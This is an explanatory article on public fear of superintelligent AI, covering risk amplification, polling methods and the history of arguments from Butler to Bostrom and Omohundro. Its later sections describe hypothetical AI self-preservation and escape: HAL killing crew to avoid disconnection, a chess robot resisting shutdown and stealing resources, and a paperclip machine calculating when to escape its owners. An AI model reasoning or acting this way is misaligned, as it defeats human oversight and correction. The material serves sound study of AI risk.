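# Public fear of superintelligent AI and the warnings of Hawking, Musk and Gates

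## What the fear is, and how a warning could change public opinion

Fear of superintelligent AI is the worry that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves and lose control of them, and that the machines will then harm or replace people. The idea is older than the electronic computer, and for a long time it was raised mainly by novelists and a few mathematicians. In 2014 and 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates voiced it in public, and by 2026 people inside AI companies were giving warnings of their own. It is hard to establish whether such warnings changed what the public believes, partly because pollsters have measured several different things as worry about AI.

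In 2014 Hawking was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, famous for his work on black holes, and Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Neither had done AI research, though Musk had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious. Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was not an AI researcher either, but he had spent decades in software and had led a company with a large laboratory that worked on AI.

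### The fear and its terms

The fear of superintelligence is the fear of a machine that people can no longer correct or stop. Most reasons to be afraid of AI have nothing to do with superintelligence. A translator may expect software to take her work, a parent may dislike how much an app records about a child, and a bank customer may dread a call from a swindler with a cloned voice. In these cases the AI does roughly what some person or company wants, and the problem is what they want. Fear of robots is about machines with bodies, which a superintelligence would not need. The two fears overlap less than films suggest, since a robot can work in a warehouse without great intelligence.

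Researchers call this loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The definition covers two scenarios. AI systems may actively undermine the controls on them in pursuit of their own goals, as in the *Terminator* films, or people may cede control passively, as businesses and governments leave more and more decisions to software until nobody can take them back. Loss of control can overlap with misuse, since somebody could release such a system on purpose. The plausibility of these scenarios is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak plausibility for them and argues that regulators who overestimate them may neglect more immediate harms, though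 it also supports continued monitoring as models grow more autonomous.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. A superintelligence is an AI that is, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's much-repeated 1997 wording, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research). *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a superintelligence surpasses people emotionally and practically as well as cognitively. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The *Terminator* version of the fear is that alignment will fail in a system too capable for people to correct.

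An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) distinguishes four classes: humanity could go extinct, stagnate permanently, reach an advanced state that is irreparably dismal, or reach a good one and then permanently ruin it. A world in which people live on indefinitely under machines that ignore their wishes could therefore count as an existential catastrophe, and a pollster who asks only about extinction will miss anyone who fears that. Bostrom also uses "humanity" to mean any intelligent life that began on Earth, which is broader than what most people mean when they answer a poll.

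### How a warning travels

Most people hear a warning secondhand, from a headline or a colleague, and it changes each time it is passed on. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) set out a framework for this process, to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause great alarm. Its main example was the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which was unlikely to kill anyone but devastated the plant's owner and brought stricter regulation and more public opposition to the whole nuclear industry. Radon gas in houses was the opposite case, a serious hazard that drew little public interest.

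The framework draws on communications theory. A source sends out signals, and a transmitter receives them, strengthens some, weakens or drops others, and sends on a new message. Kasperson and colleagues call each transmitter an amplification station. Stations include the scientist who assesses the risk, the news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Suppose a famous physicist tells an interviewer that intelligent machines could end the human race. An editor filters the interview, keeping that sentence and cutting twenty minutes about black holes. A reader decodes the sentence and then judges it by a mental shortcut, perhaps by how easily a film scene comes to mind. She attaches a value to it, for instance that companies have no right to gamble with everyone's lives, and discusses it with friends. She forms an intention, to support a new law or to forget the matter,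 and may or may not act on it. The danger can seem larger or smaller to her after each step, and she becomes a station herself when she retells the story.

How much a warning raises public concern depends on the volume of information, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what its symbols call to mind. Volume can raise concern even when the coverage is balanced, because reassuring statements may not cancel frightening ones. Kasperson and colleagues also expect public debate among experts to increase concern where people already fear the risk, so a scientist who contradicts a celebrity to calm the public could add to that concern. They argue that a prestigious source can make up for thin factual content, at least in the short run.

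Once the information has spread, society responds, and the response amplifies or dampens the risk again. Political groups may adopt the issue, and a technology may acquire a stigma. People also ask what an event foreshadows, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many may disturb few people outside the victims' families, because everyone understands trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar technology can look like the first of many. Resignations of officials on grounds of conscience also have high signal value, because the public may conclude that managers are concealing the risk. The consequences then spread like ripples in a pond. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or and ordered its incineration, French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by over 25% for all producers,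 including the French.

The social amplification framework is more useful for deciding where to look than for making predictions. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling", and Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, still presented it as a conceptual framework 24 years later. Some evidence supports it. *Social amplification of risk*, a study of 128 hazard events, found that amplification substantially shaped the social and economic impacts, in ways that depended systematically on the kind of hazard. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite a study by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it described grew as it was passed on. Superintelligence is an awkward fit for the framework. Kasperson and colleagues had leaks and accidents in mind, and no superintelligence has yet caused one,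 so the warning itself has to serve as the event. They also don't use "amplified" to mean "exaggerated", since they reject the notion of a true risk that society then distorts.

### What a warning does to the person who hears it

If a famous warning did make people more worried about AI, it could have done so in different ways.

A warning may have persuaded people that the danger is real. If so, people who had thought a catastrophe very unlikely would now give it a higher chance. An experimenter could test what persuaded them by showing everyone the same words, attributed to Hawking for some readers and to an unnamed engineer for others. If opinion moved only under Hawking's name, people were relying on his authority. Agar and Vilaça draw a related distinction between worry that grows because of new evidence and worry that grows for any other reason, such as a gripping film. They suspect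 that stories like *Terminator* have given superintelligence more than its fair share of worry. But they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate it is hard to say what a fair share would be.

A warning may instead remind people of a danger they had already accepted. Someone who came to believe as a teenager, after seeing a film, that machines might one day turn on us may go a year or more without thinking about it. Salience is social scientists' word for how high people rank an issue among their concerns. If a warning worked through salience, more people would mention AI unprompted while estimates of the danger's likelihood stayed flat, and the effect would probably fade as news coverage declined. Kasperson and colleagues describe a way this might happen, in which repeated stories draw attention to one risk and away from others, and a large volume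 of them stirs up latent fears. The psychologist Elke Weber, whom Agar and Vilaça follow, holds that people have a "finite pool of worry". If so, concern about AI should grow at the expense of some other concern, such as climate change, and a poll asking people to rank issues could test this.

A warning may also make the worry respectable, without necessarily changing what people believe. Before 2014, people who told their colleagues that they feared intelligent machines risked not being taken seriously; afterwards they could cite Hawking. Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* describes social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that will make others think well of us, and notes that it can be stronger with an interviewer than on a form filled in alone. A pollster could therefore ask half the sample the same question by telephone and half online. If people admitted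 less worry to an interviewer than online before the warning, and the gap closed after it, respectability would be a good explanation, as would a rise in people's estimates of how many scientists or neighbours share the worry.

These effects can reinforce one another. A person who feels free to discuss the danger will hear more arguments for it and may be persuaded. A single survey question about worry cannot separate the effects.

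### Why polls give such different numbers

Pollsters ask about the danger from AI in several ways. The questions and percentages below are invented to show how widely the results can vary.

| Invented question | Answers that count | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| How worried are you, if at all, that AI could one day threaten the human race? | "Very" or "somewhat" worried | 55% |
| How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction in the next 50 years? | "Moderately likely" or more | 20% |
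| In your own words, what are the biggest threats to humanity's survival? | Any mention of AI | 9% |
| From this list of 20 issues, rank the five that matter most to your vote. | AI among the five | 4% |

Suppose a nurse has heard the warnings and thinks there may be something in them. She ticks "somewhat worried" on a survey, since she can worry about many things at once. She puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred, so she does not call it even moderately likely. Asked to name threats in her own words, she mentions nuclear war and climate change, and she votes on hospitals and rent. Her answers are consistent, but only the first would place her among the people who fear AI.

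Her worry is consistent with her low estimate because a small chance of losing everything can be worth worrying about. Bostrom gives an extreme example of this reasoning. If the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future human lives, then cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, saves an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, a hundred million. He gives possible future people the same weight as living ones, which many philosophers and voters would reject, but someone can find the argument somewhat persuasive without accepting the arithmetic.

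Small choices by the pollster also change the results. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked Americans which issue had mattered most to their vote. When the economy was on a list of options, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it in their own words. Likewise, more people will call AI a threat when it is on a list than when the question is open. Framing, which means presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out, has similar effects. In 2005, 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", while 44% favoured letting doctors assist them "in committing suicide". Earlier questions also affect later answers. In December 2008, 88% said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country when asked just after a question about President Bush, compared with 78% without that question. A question about killer robots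 could similarly affect answers to the next question.

Two American polls from the spring and early summer of 2023 produced very different median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction over roughly the next century, 1% in one and 15% in the other. Both appear in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group kept updating until 2024.

### Change over time, and its cause

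If one firm found 40% of Americans worried about AI in the autumn of 2014 and another found 55% a year later, the difference might come from the surveys rather than a change in opinion. One firm may have asked about "worry" and the other about "concern", or only one may have offered "somewhat" as an answer. To avoid this problem, pollsters repeat a tracking question in the same words at different dates, and try to keep the neighbouring questions and the interview method the same. Keeping the method the same is difficult for the years that matter here, because Pew Research Center moved its American surveys from live telephone calls to an online panel between about 2014 and 2020, and reports that the move complicated some of its trends.

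Two polls can differ by chance even when their wording is identical. If each surveys 1,000 people and opinion is near an even split, the difference from sampling error alone will be within about four percentage points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 1,000)) in 19 pairs of polls out of 20.

A fifteen-point rise on a tracking question would be a real change in opinion, but the warning might not have caused it. In the same year, people will also have seen new films and products and read about jobs lost to software. Comparing people who heard the warning with people who missed it doesn't help much, because those who follow technology news may already have been more or less worried than everyone else before any celebrity spoke.

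A survey experiment is the only method described here that deals with this problem. Researchers recruit, say, 2,000 people and randomly assign each of them to one of two groups. One group reads a short warning, the other reads an unrelated text of the same length, and both then answer the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups are similar on average in age, prior fear of machines and even traits that nobody thought to measure. If 48% of those who read the warning call the danger likely, compared with 41% of the others, the estimated effect is seven percentage points, more than the four or so that chance would readily produce. Pew Research Center tests its own question wording in the same way, by giving each half of a sample a different version of a question.

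The researchers learn how that text affects people who sit down to read it. Somebody scrolling past a headline pays less attention, and a change that people report within minutes may be gone in a month, so a careful study questions them again later. Some participants may guess the purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. After years of headlines, members of the comparison group have met the argument too, so the experiment measures only what one more warning adds. Nobody could randomly assign half the public to miss the news in 2014, and no later experiment can fully measure how Hawking's words affected the people who heard them first.

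## Early arguments that machines could overtake people, 1863 to 2000

People were arguing that machines might overtake them a century and a half before Hawking, Musk and Gates took up the subject. In the 1860s the argument was an analogy with evolution, perhaps made half in jest. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave it premises that critics could dispute, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy concluded that researchers should abandon some of their work.

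### Butler and the evolution of machines

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who farmed sheep inland and had recently read *On the Origin of Species*. He argued that machines had advanced from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than animals had ever changed, and that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals. People were also giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would serve them as intellect serves us. He predicted that we would eventually be to machines what the horse and the dog are to us.

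Butler gave an early description of people passively giving up control to machines. He expected the machines to treat people as well as a sensible farmer treats his stock, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He still called for a war to the death against every machine, and added that if this was impossible, humanity's servitude had already begun.

It is unclear how seriously Butler meant his 1863 letter. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, reports that commentators still disagree about whether he was supporting Darwin or criticising him. In 1865 Butler argued nearly the reverse, that tools are extra limbs which have improved the human race. He returned to the fear in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which portrays machines as parasites on their makers, and later complained that some reviewers had read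 its machine chapters as an attempt to ridicule Darwin. When The Press reprinted the letter in 1935, the editors called it the most notable of his contributions to the paper. By then machines could do far more than in 1863, but nobody had yet explained how one might think.

### Turing and Wiener on machines that learn

Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, offered an explanation on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it. The machine would record everything it did, look up past situations that resembled the present one, and choose whatever had turned out well before. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it, using two keys that stood for pleasure and pain.

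Turing thought that once the method worked, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he thought we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. He gave no reason why they would want control. He seems to have assumed that control would pass to whoever was most able, which does not follow, since clever people often work for less clever ones.

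Turing's listeners mostly disputed whether a machine could think at all. On 15 May 1951 he gave another BBC talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", in a series on the new machines. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts the usual audience for a talk on that station at around 90,000. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, Turing asked in the talk what would become of us if a machine came to think more intelligently than we do. The only review Jones found was by Martin Armstrong in *The Listener*. Armstrong disliked the idea of thinking machines because he thought it misused the word "think", but said it did not frighten him. Two other speakers in the series were more reassuring than Turing. Douglas Hartree said that a computer carries out its instructions blindly, and Max Newman compared it to a train that goes wherever the points send it, though Newman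 doubted that programmers could always predict the result. Some newspapers had been less calm in the mid-1940s, warning that "the controlled monster" could soon become "the monster in control".

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. His evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its strategy after studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

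Wiener saw two dangers in such machines, and neither requires the machine to be hostile. The first is that a machine may work so fast that it finishes its task long before anyone understands what it is doing, so people who could in principle turn it off may not know in time that they should. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because his limbs send him no information about their position. The second is that the machine may have the wrong goal. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles. A machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games could win on points while the nation is destroyed, if the rules of the game left out survival. Wiener therefore wanted people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now call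 this the alignment problem.

He also thought that wanting a machine to be both clever and obedient was contradictory, as it had been with slaves. He supposed that educated Greek slaves must often have managed their Roman masters.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* the same year that a machine has no will of its own and returns only what people have put into it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he later wrote of Wiener's "obsession" with the dangers of automation. Samuel's reply in *Science* misses Wiener's main point, that a machine with no will can still do harm by following its instructions, as the bottle factory does when it ruins its owner.

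Wiener reached a wider public than Turing. A newspaper clipping reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* carries the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". His last book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, won a National Book Award after his death (The Marginalian, 2019).

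### Good's intelligence explosion

Turing had said that machines would improve quickly once they could learn. I. J. Good, who had worked with him as a wartime codebreaker, gave a reason, which was that the machines would take over the work of improving machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, used "ultraintelligent" for roughly what later writers call superintelligent. His argument can be set out in steps, though he left the fourth one unstated:

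1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and therefore a better one than itself, if people built it and it was the best they could do.
4. The better machine could do the same in its turn, and so could each of its successors.
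5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, so he needed a reason to expect one. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only human-level intelligence would be a poor bargain, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the price. He gave no evidence for that figure, though much of his argument depends on it. In an earlier version, Good (1962) imagined educating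 a machine to the level of "the baby Newton and better", teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one.

Good was worried about the machine but wanted it built. He opened his paper by writing that human survival depends on building one early. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that this value could be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant. He thought ultraintelligence would more probably than not arrive before 2000, but it did not. In a biographical note in 1998 he wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

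The paper attracted little attention for years, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good*. Later writers often quoted the passage about the explosion, but some left out the proviso about docility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, omitted it in a paper that is otherwise among the most careful treatments of Good's idea.

### When redesign speeds up and when it slows down

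Whether the fourth step leads to an explosion depends on how long each redesign takes. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …, which never exceeds 12 / (1 − ½) = 24 months, however many redesigns there are. If each redesign instead takes 10% longer than the last, the total grows without limit.

| Redesign | Months, if each takes half as long | Total so far | Months, if each takes 10% longer | Total so far |
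|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 6 | 18 | 13.2 | 25.2 |
| 3rd | 3 | 21 | 14.5 | 39.7 |
| 5th | 0.75 | 23.25 | 17.6 | 73.3 |
| 10th | 0.02 | 23.98 | 28.3 | 191.2 |

In the slower case, the tenth redesign arrives after about 16 years and the twentieth after about 57. The machines keep improving, but each redesign takes longer than the last, so there is no intelligence explosion.

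The example assumes an answer to the most important question, which is how much machines can increase intelligence by using the intelligence they already have. The time a redesign takes is roughly its difficulty divided by the designer's ability. For each redesign to take half as long as the last, the ratio of ability to difficulty must double each time. If each new machine is 50% more able than the last but the next improvement is 65% harder to find, each redesign takes 10% longer, because 1.65 / 1.5 = 1.1. So someone can accept that machines will design better machines and still deny that there will be an intelligence explosion.

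The halving also cannot go on forever. On the schedule above, the 26th redesign would take less than a second, too little time to make or test a new chip. A real intelligence explosion would have to level off somewhere, but for the argument to work, it only has to do so far above human ability.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the returns as an open problem and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. What mattered there was *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. Below 1 the reaction dies away. At 1.0006, the reactor's actual value, it doubled every two minutes, because a few of the neutrons were delayed. Without any reliance on the delayed ones, the same *k* would have doubled it every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky did not claim that minds behave like uranium.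 He used the reactor to separate three views of AI:

- In a "fizzle" the easy discoveries run out, and each gain costs exponentially more computing than the last. A million copies of a great mathematician would then do little more than one.
- In a "combustion" AI speeds up the whole economy, perhaps until it doubles every month to a year, but no single system pulls far ahead of the rest.
- In an "explosion" one system improves its own software, acquires more hardware, and outruns everybody before anyone can respond.

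Yudkowsky favoured the last. He argued that evolution did not need exponentially more time to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than it had needed for the step before, which suggests that gains in intelligence do not become prohibitively hard. People have also never been able to use scientific progress to speed up their own neurons, as an AI could use it to get faster processors. Neither argument is conclusive, because evolution works very differently from engineering, and until recently nobody could measure the returns directly. By 2026 AI was doing enough AI research for evaluators to try to measure them.

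### Vinge and Joy turn the argument into an alarm

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought Good had described runaway machine intelligence but missed its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), first presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, gave the name "Singularity" to the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over progress and people can no longer forecast what comes next. Vinge thought such intelligence might come from machines on their own, networks that "wake up", people joining with computers, or improvements to human biology. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

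Vinge's main addition to Good's argument was the claim that nobody could prevent or contain superhuman machines. He argued that even if every government were in deadly fear of the Singularity, each advance in automation would bring so much economic and military advantage that a ban would only hand that advantage to someone else. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their output for safety. Vinge compared such a machine to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. One hour for them would be about 114 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Vinge also argued that building strict rules into the machine would fail, because the rules would make it less capable and competitors would prefer the version without them. He considered human extinction possible and thought there might be worse outcomes.

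Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1993 was perhaps ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case people might never automate chip design, and progress in hardware would level off, an outcome also called a fizzle. The word "Singularity" caught on, but its best-known promoter, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, used it largely to promise longer lives and a merger of people and machines.

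A conversation with Kurzweil in 1998 alarmed Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy argued that intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology posed dangers that nuclear weapons did not. Robots and engineered organisms might copy themselves, and a small group might eventually make them with knowledge and ordinary equipment, without the resources of a state. Joy expected computers to be a million times as powerful by about 2030, which he thought would be enough to create a robot species that could displace ours. He feared that his own work on software might help to build it.

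Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that researchers should give up the most dangerous lines of inquiry. Kurzweil shared many of Joy's forecasts but rejected this remedy because he thought a ban would drive the work underground and deprive people of its benefits. John Seely Brown, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid objected that Joy had assumed technology would advance in a straight line and had left out the institutions that redirect it, as public opposition had already done with genetically modified food. No moratorium on AI followed. Joy's essay added little to what Butler, Good and Vinge had already said about machines overtaking people, and it received wide press coverage more because he was a leading technologist than because of any new argument.

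### The machines of fiction

Far more people learned of the danger from plays and films than from Good's paper. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, an early survey of computer stories, traces the idea of machines that become conscious and turn on their makers back to *Erewhon*. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in Prague in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. His robots are artificial people whom a company sells as cheap workers. After one of its scientists makes them more human, they revolt and kill everyone except one builder. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Good advised on, the spaceship's computer HAL 9000 kills four of the five astronauts after discovering that two of them plan to disconnect it. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet decides that all people are a threat, starts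 a nuclear war and sends a machine in human form to hunt down a survivor's mother.

In *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator*, the machines become enemies that resent people or judge them dangerous, and they have bodies that people can fight. Good's premises concern only a machine's ability to design. He wondered whether an ultraintelligent machine could feel pain, but he treated this as a separate ethical question, and the intelligence explosion would follow whether or not the machine was conscious. Wiener's machines have no ill will and carry out their instructions exactly. The early fiction closest to these arguments may be a chapter that George Eliot published in 1879, in which unconscious machines that can repair and reproduce themselves slowly replace a human race that has grown feeble by depending on them.

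HAL speaks as if it had feelings, but the reason it gives for killing is that the astronauts would endanger the mission. A machine that resists disconnection in order to finish its task is close to what Wiener feared. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) later explained in general terms why a machine with almost any goal might behave like this.

The objection that computers have no feelings, and so could never hate us, works against *The Terminator* but not against Good's argument about redesign or Wiener's about badly chosen goals. A person who knows only the film may tell a pollster that AI is frightening without having met either argument. Good complained in 1965 that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed the intelligence explosion, and he thought the stories worth taking seriously. Science fiction kept the idea in circulation for decades, but a killer robot is much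 easier to picture than an overstocked bottle factory, and many newspapers illustrated the warnings of 2014 with the Terminator.

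## The case that superintelligence would be dangerous, 2000 to 2014

I. J. Good had left open whether the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile. Between 2000 and 2014, three writers argued that nobody should expect docility by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the problem full time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Steve Omohundro was a computer scientist with his own company, Self-Aware Systems. Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

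Their case goes as follows. A machine can be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal. Whatever its goal, subgoals such as staying switched on and acquiring resources will help it succeed. People cannot easily state a goal that covers everything they care about. A machine with a badly chosen goal may behave well for as long as people can still stop it. So people have to work out how to control such a machine before they build it.

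The best-known illustration is a machine that makes paperclips, which Bostrom used in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team makes a mistake in a superintelligence's goals, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Because the goal is so silly, the example makes it clear that the danger doesn't come from hatred or ambition.

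### Intelligence without good values

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the first step of the argument the orthogonality thesis. He proposed that intelligence varies independently of final goals, the goals an agent pursues for their own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which is as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing a disease. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

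Many people expect intelligence to bring good values with it. In 2008 the AI researcher Mark Waser argued that ethics is an attractor, a state that intelligent behaviour tends to settle into. Bostrom answered this kind of objection with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays. Bostrom added that even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might plan superbly and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

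Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips holds partly because of how he defines superintelligence. In 2003 he had defined it more broadly, to include wisdom and social skills, and had expected it to surpass people at moral thinking. A reader may reasonably doubt that anything fully wise could devote itself to paperclips. But the argument doesn't depend on the machine being wise, because one that was superb at planning and had no moral understanding would be dangerous enough.

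The thesis is also only about what is possible. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. This leaves open how likely engineers are to build one. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi than one with humanlike values. Since then, developers have built their most capable systems by training them on vast amounts of human writing, so a machine that cares only about pi now looks less likely than it did in 2012. Most critics accept the thesis in its modest form. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted the wider case, which of its premises he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

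### Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their makers explicitly counteract them. His example was a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in Memphis in March 2008, he predicted that a powerful enough one would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources. He compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would behave this way without any desire to do harm, because it can't play chess if it is unplugged and its goal gives no weight to anything else.

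Bostrom called the general claim instrumental convergence and described five subgoals that would serve a wide range of final goals. For the paperclip machine they work out like this:

- Self-preservation: if the owners scrap the machine, it makes no more paperclips.
- Keeping its goal: if the owners reprogram it to make staples, there will be fewer paperclips, so by its present goal it has a reason to stop them.
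- Greater intelligence: a cleverer machine will find better ways to make paperclips.
- Better technology: more efficient factories get more paperclips out of each ton of steel.
- More resources: with more steel, energy and land it can make more paperclips, and people are using a good deal of all three.

Yudkowsky had made the last of these points in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), where he wrote that an AI need not hate you to harm you, since you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

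The most common objection is that machines have no drive to dominate. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, wrote in 2015 that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of a domineering male onto the idea of intelligence. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in 2019 that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social primates and that nobody needs to build it into a machine. Omohundro had heard versions of this objection for years, and in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he recalled people standing up in his lectures, red in the face, and others telling him that his argument was anthropomorphic or applied only to evolved creatures.

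Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, answered LeCun with a toy problem. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If pressing the button carries no penalty, the plan that maximises the reward includes pressing it. The robot needs no survival instinct for this because, as Russell liked to say, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for a related reason. Hardly anybody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because not doing it would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

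So Pinker's and LeCun's objection misses Omohundro's argument. LeCun's better reply to Russell was that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such an open-ended objective without safeguards. The next problem is whether engineers could build good enough safeguards, starting with an off switch.

### Switching it off

Suppose the paperclip machine makes a million clips a day and its owners plan to scrap it in ten years. If it cooperates, it will make 3.65 billion clips (1,000,000 × 365 × 10). If it escapes their control, it will run for a hundred years and make 36.5 billion. If it tries and fails, they will scrap it that day and it will make no more. If its chance of success is *p*, trying to escape yields an expected *p* × 36.5 billion clips. A machine that maximises the expected number of clips will therefore try to escape when *p* is above 10%.

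The owners can therefore safely switch the machine off only while it is weak. Omohundro followed this reasoning to its conclusion in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on the Self-Aware Systems website. If the chess robot believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it gains a subgoal of permanently stopping the roboticist, and a simple chess goal gives it no reason to avoid murder.

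Giving a machine a smaller goal does not necessarily limit what it does. Bostrom considered a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still raise the probability that there are 32, and that each meets the specification, by counting them again and then building better instruments for counting them. If extra checking has no downside for the machine, it never has a reason to stop. An engineer could penalise extra checking or tell the machine to stop once it is 99% sure. Either change would deal with this example, but Omohundro warned that simple fixes like these tend to create complex incentives that bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form.

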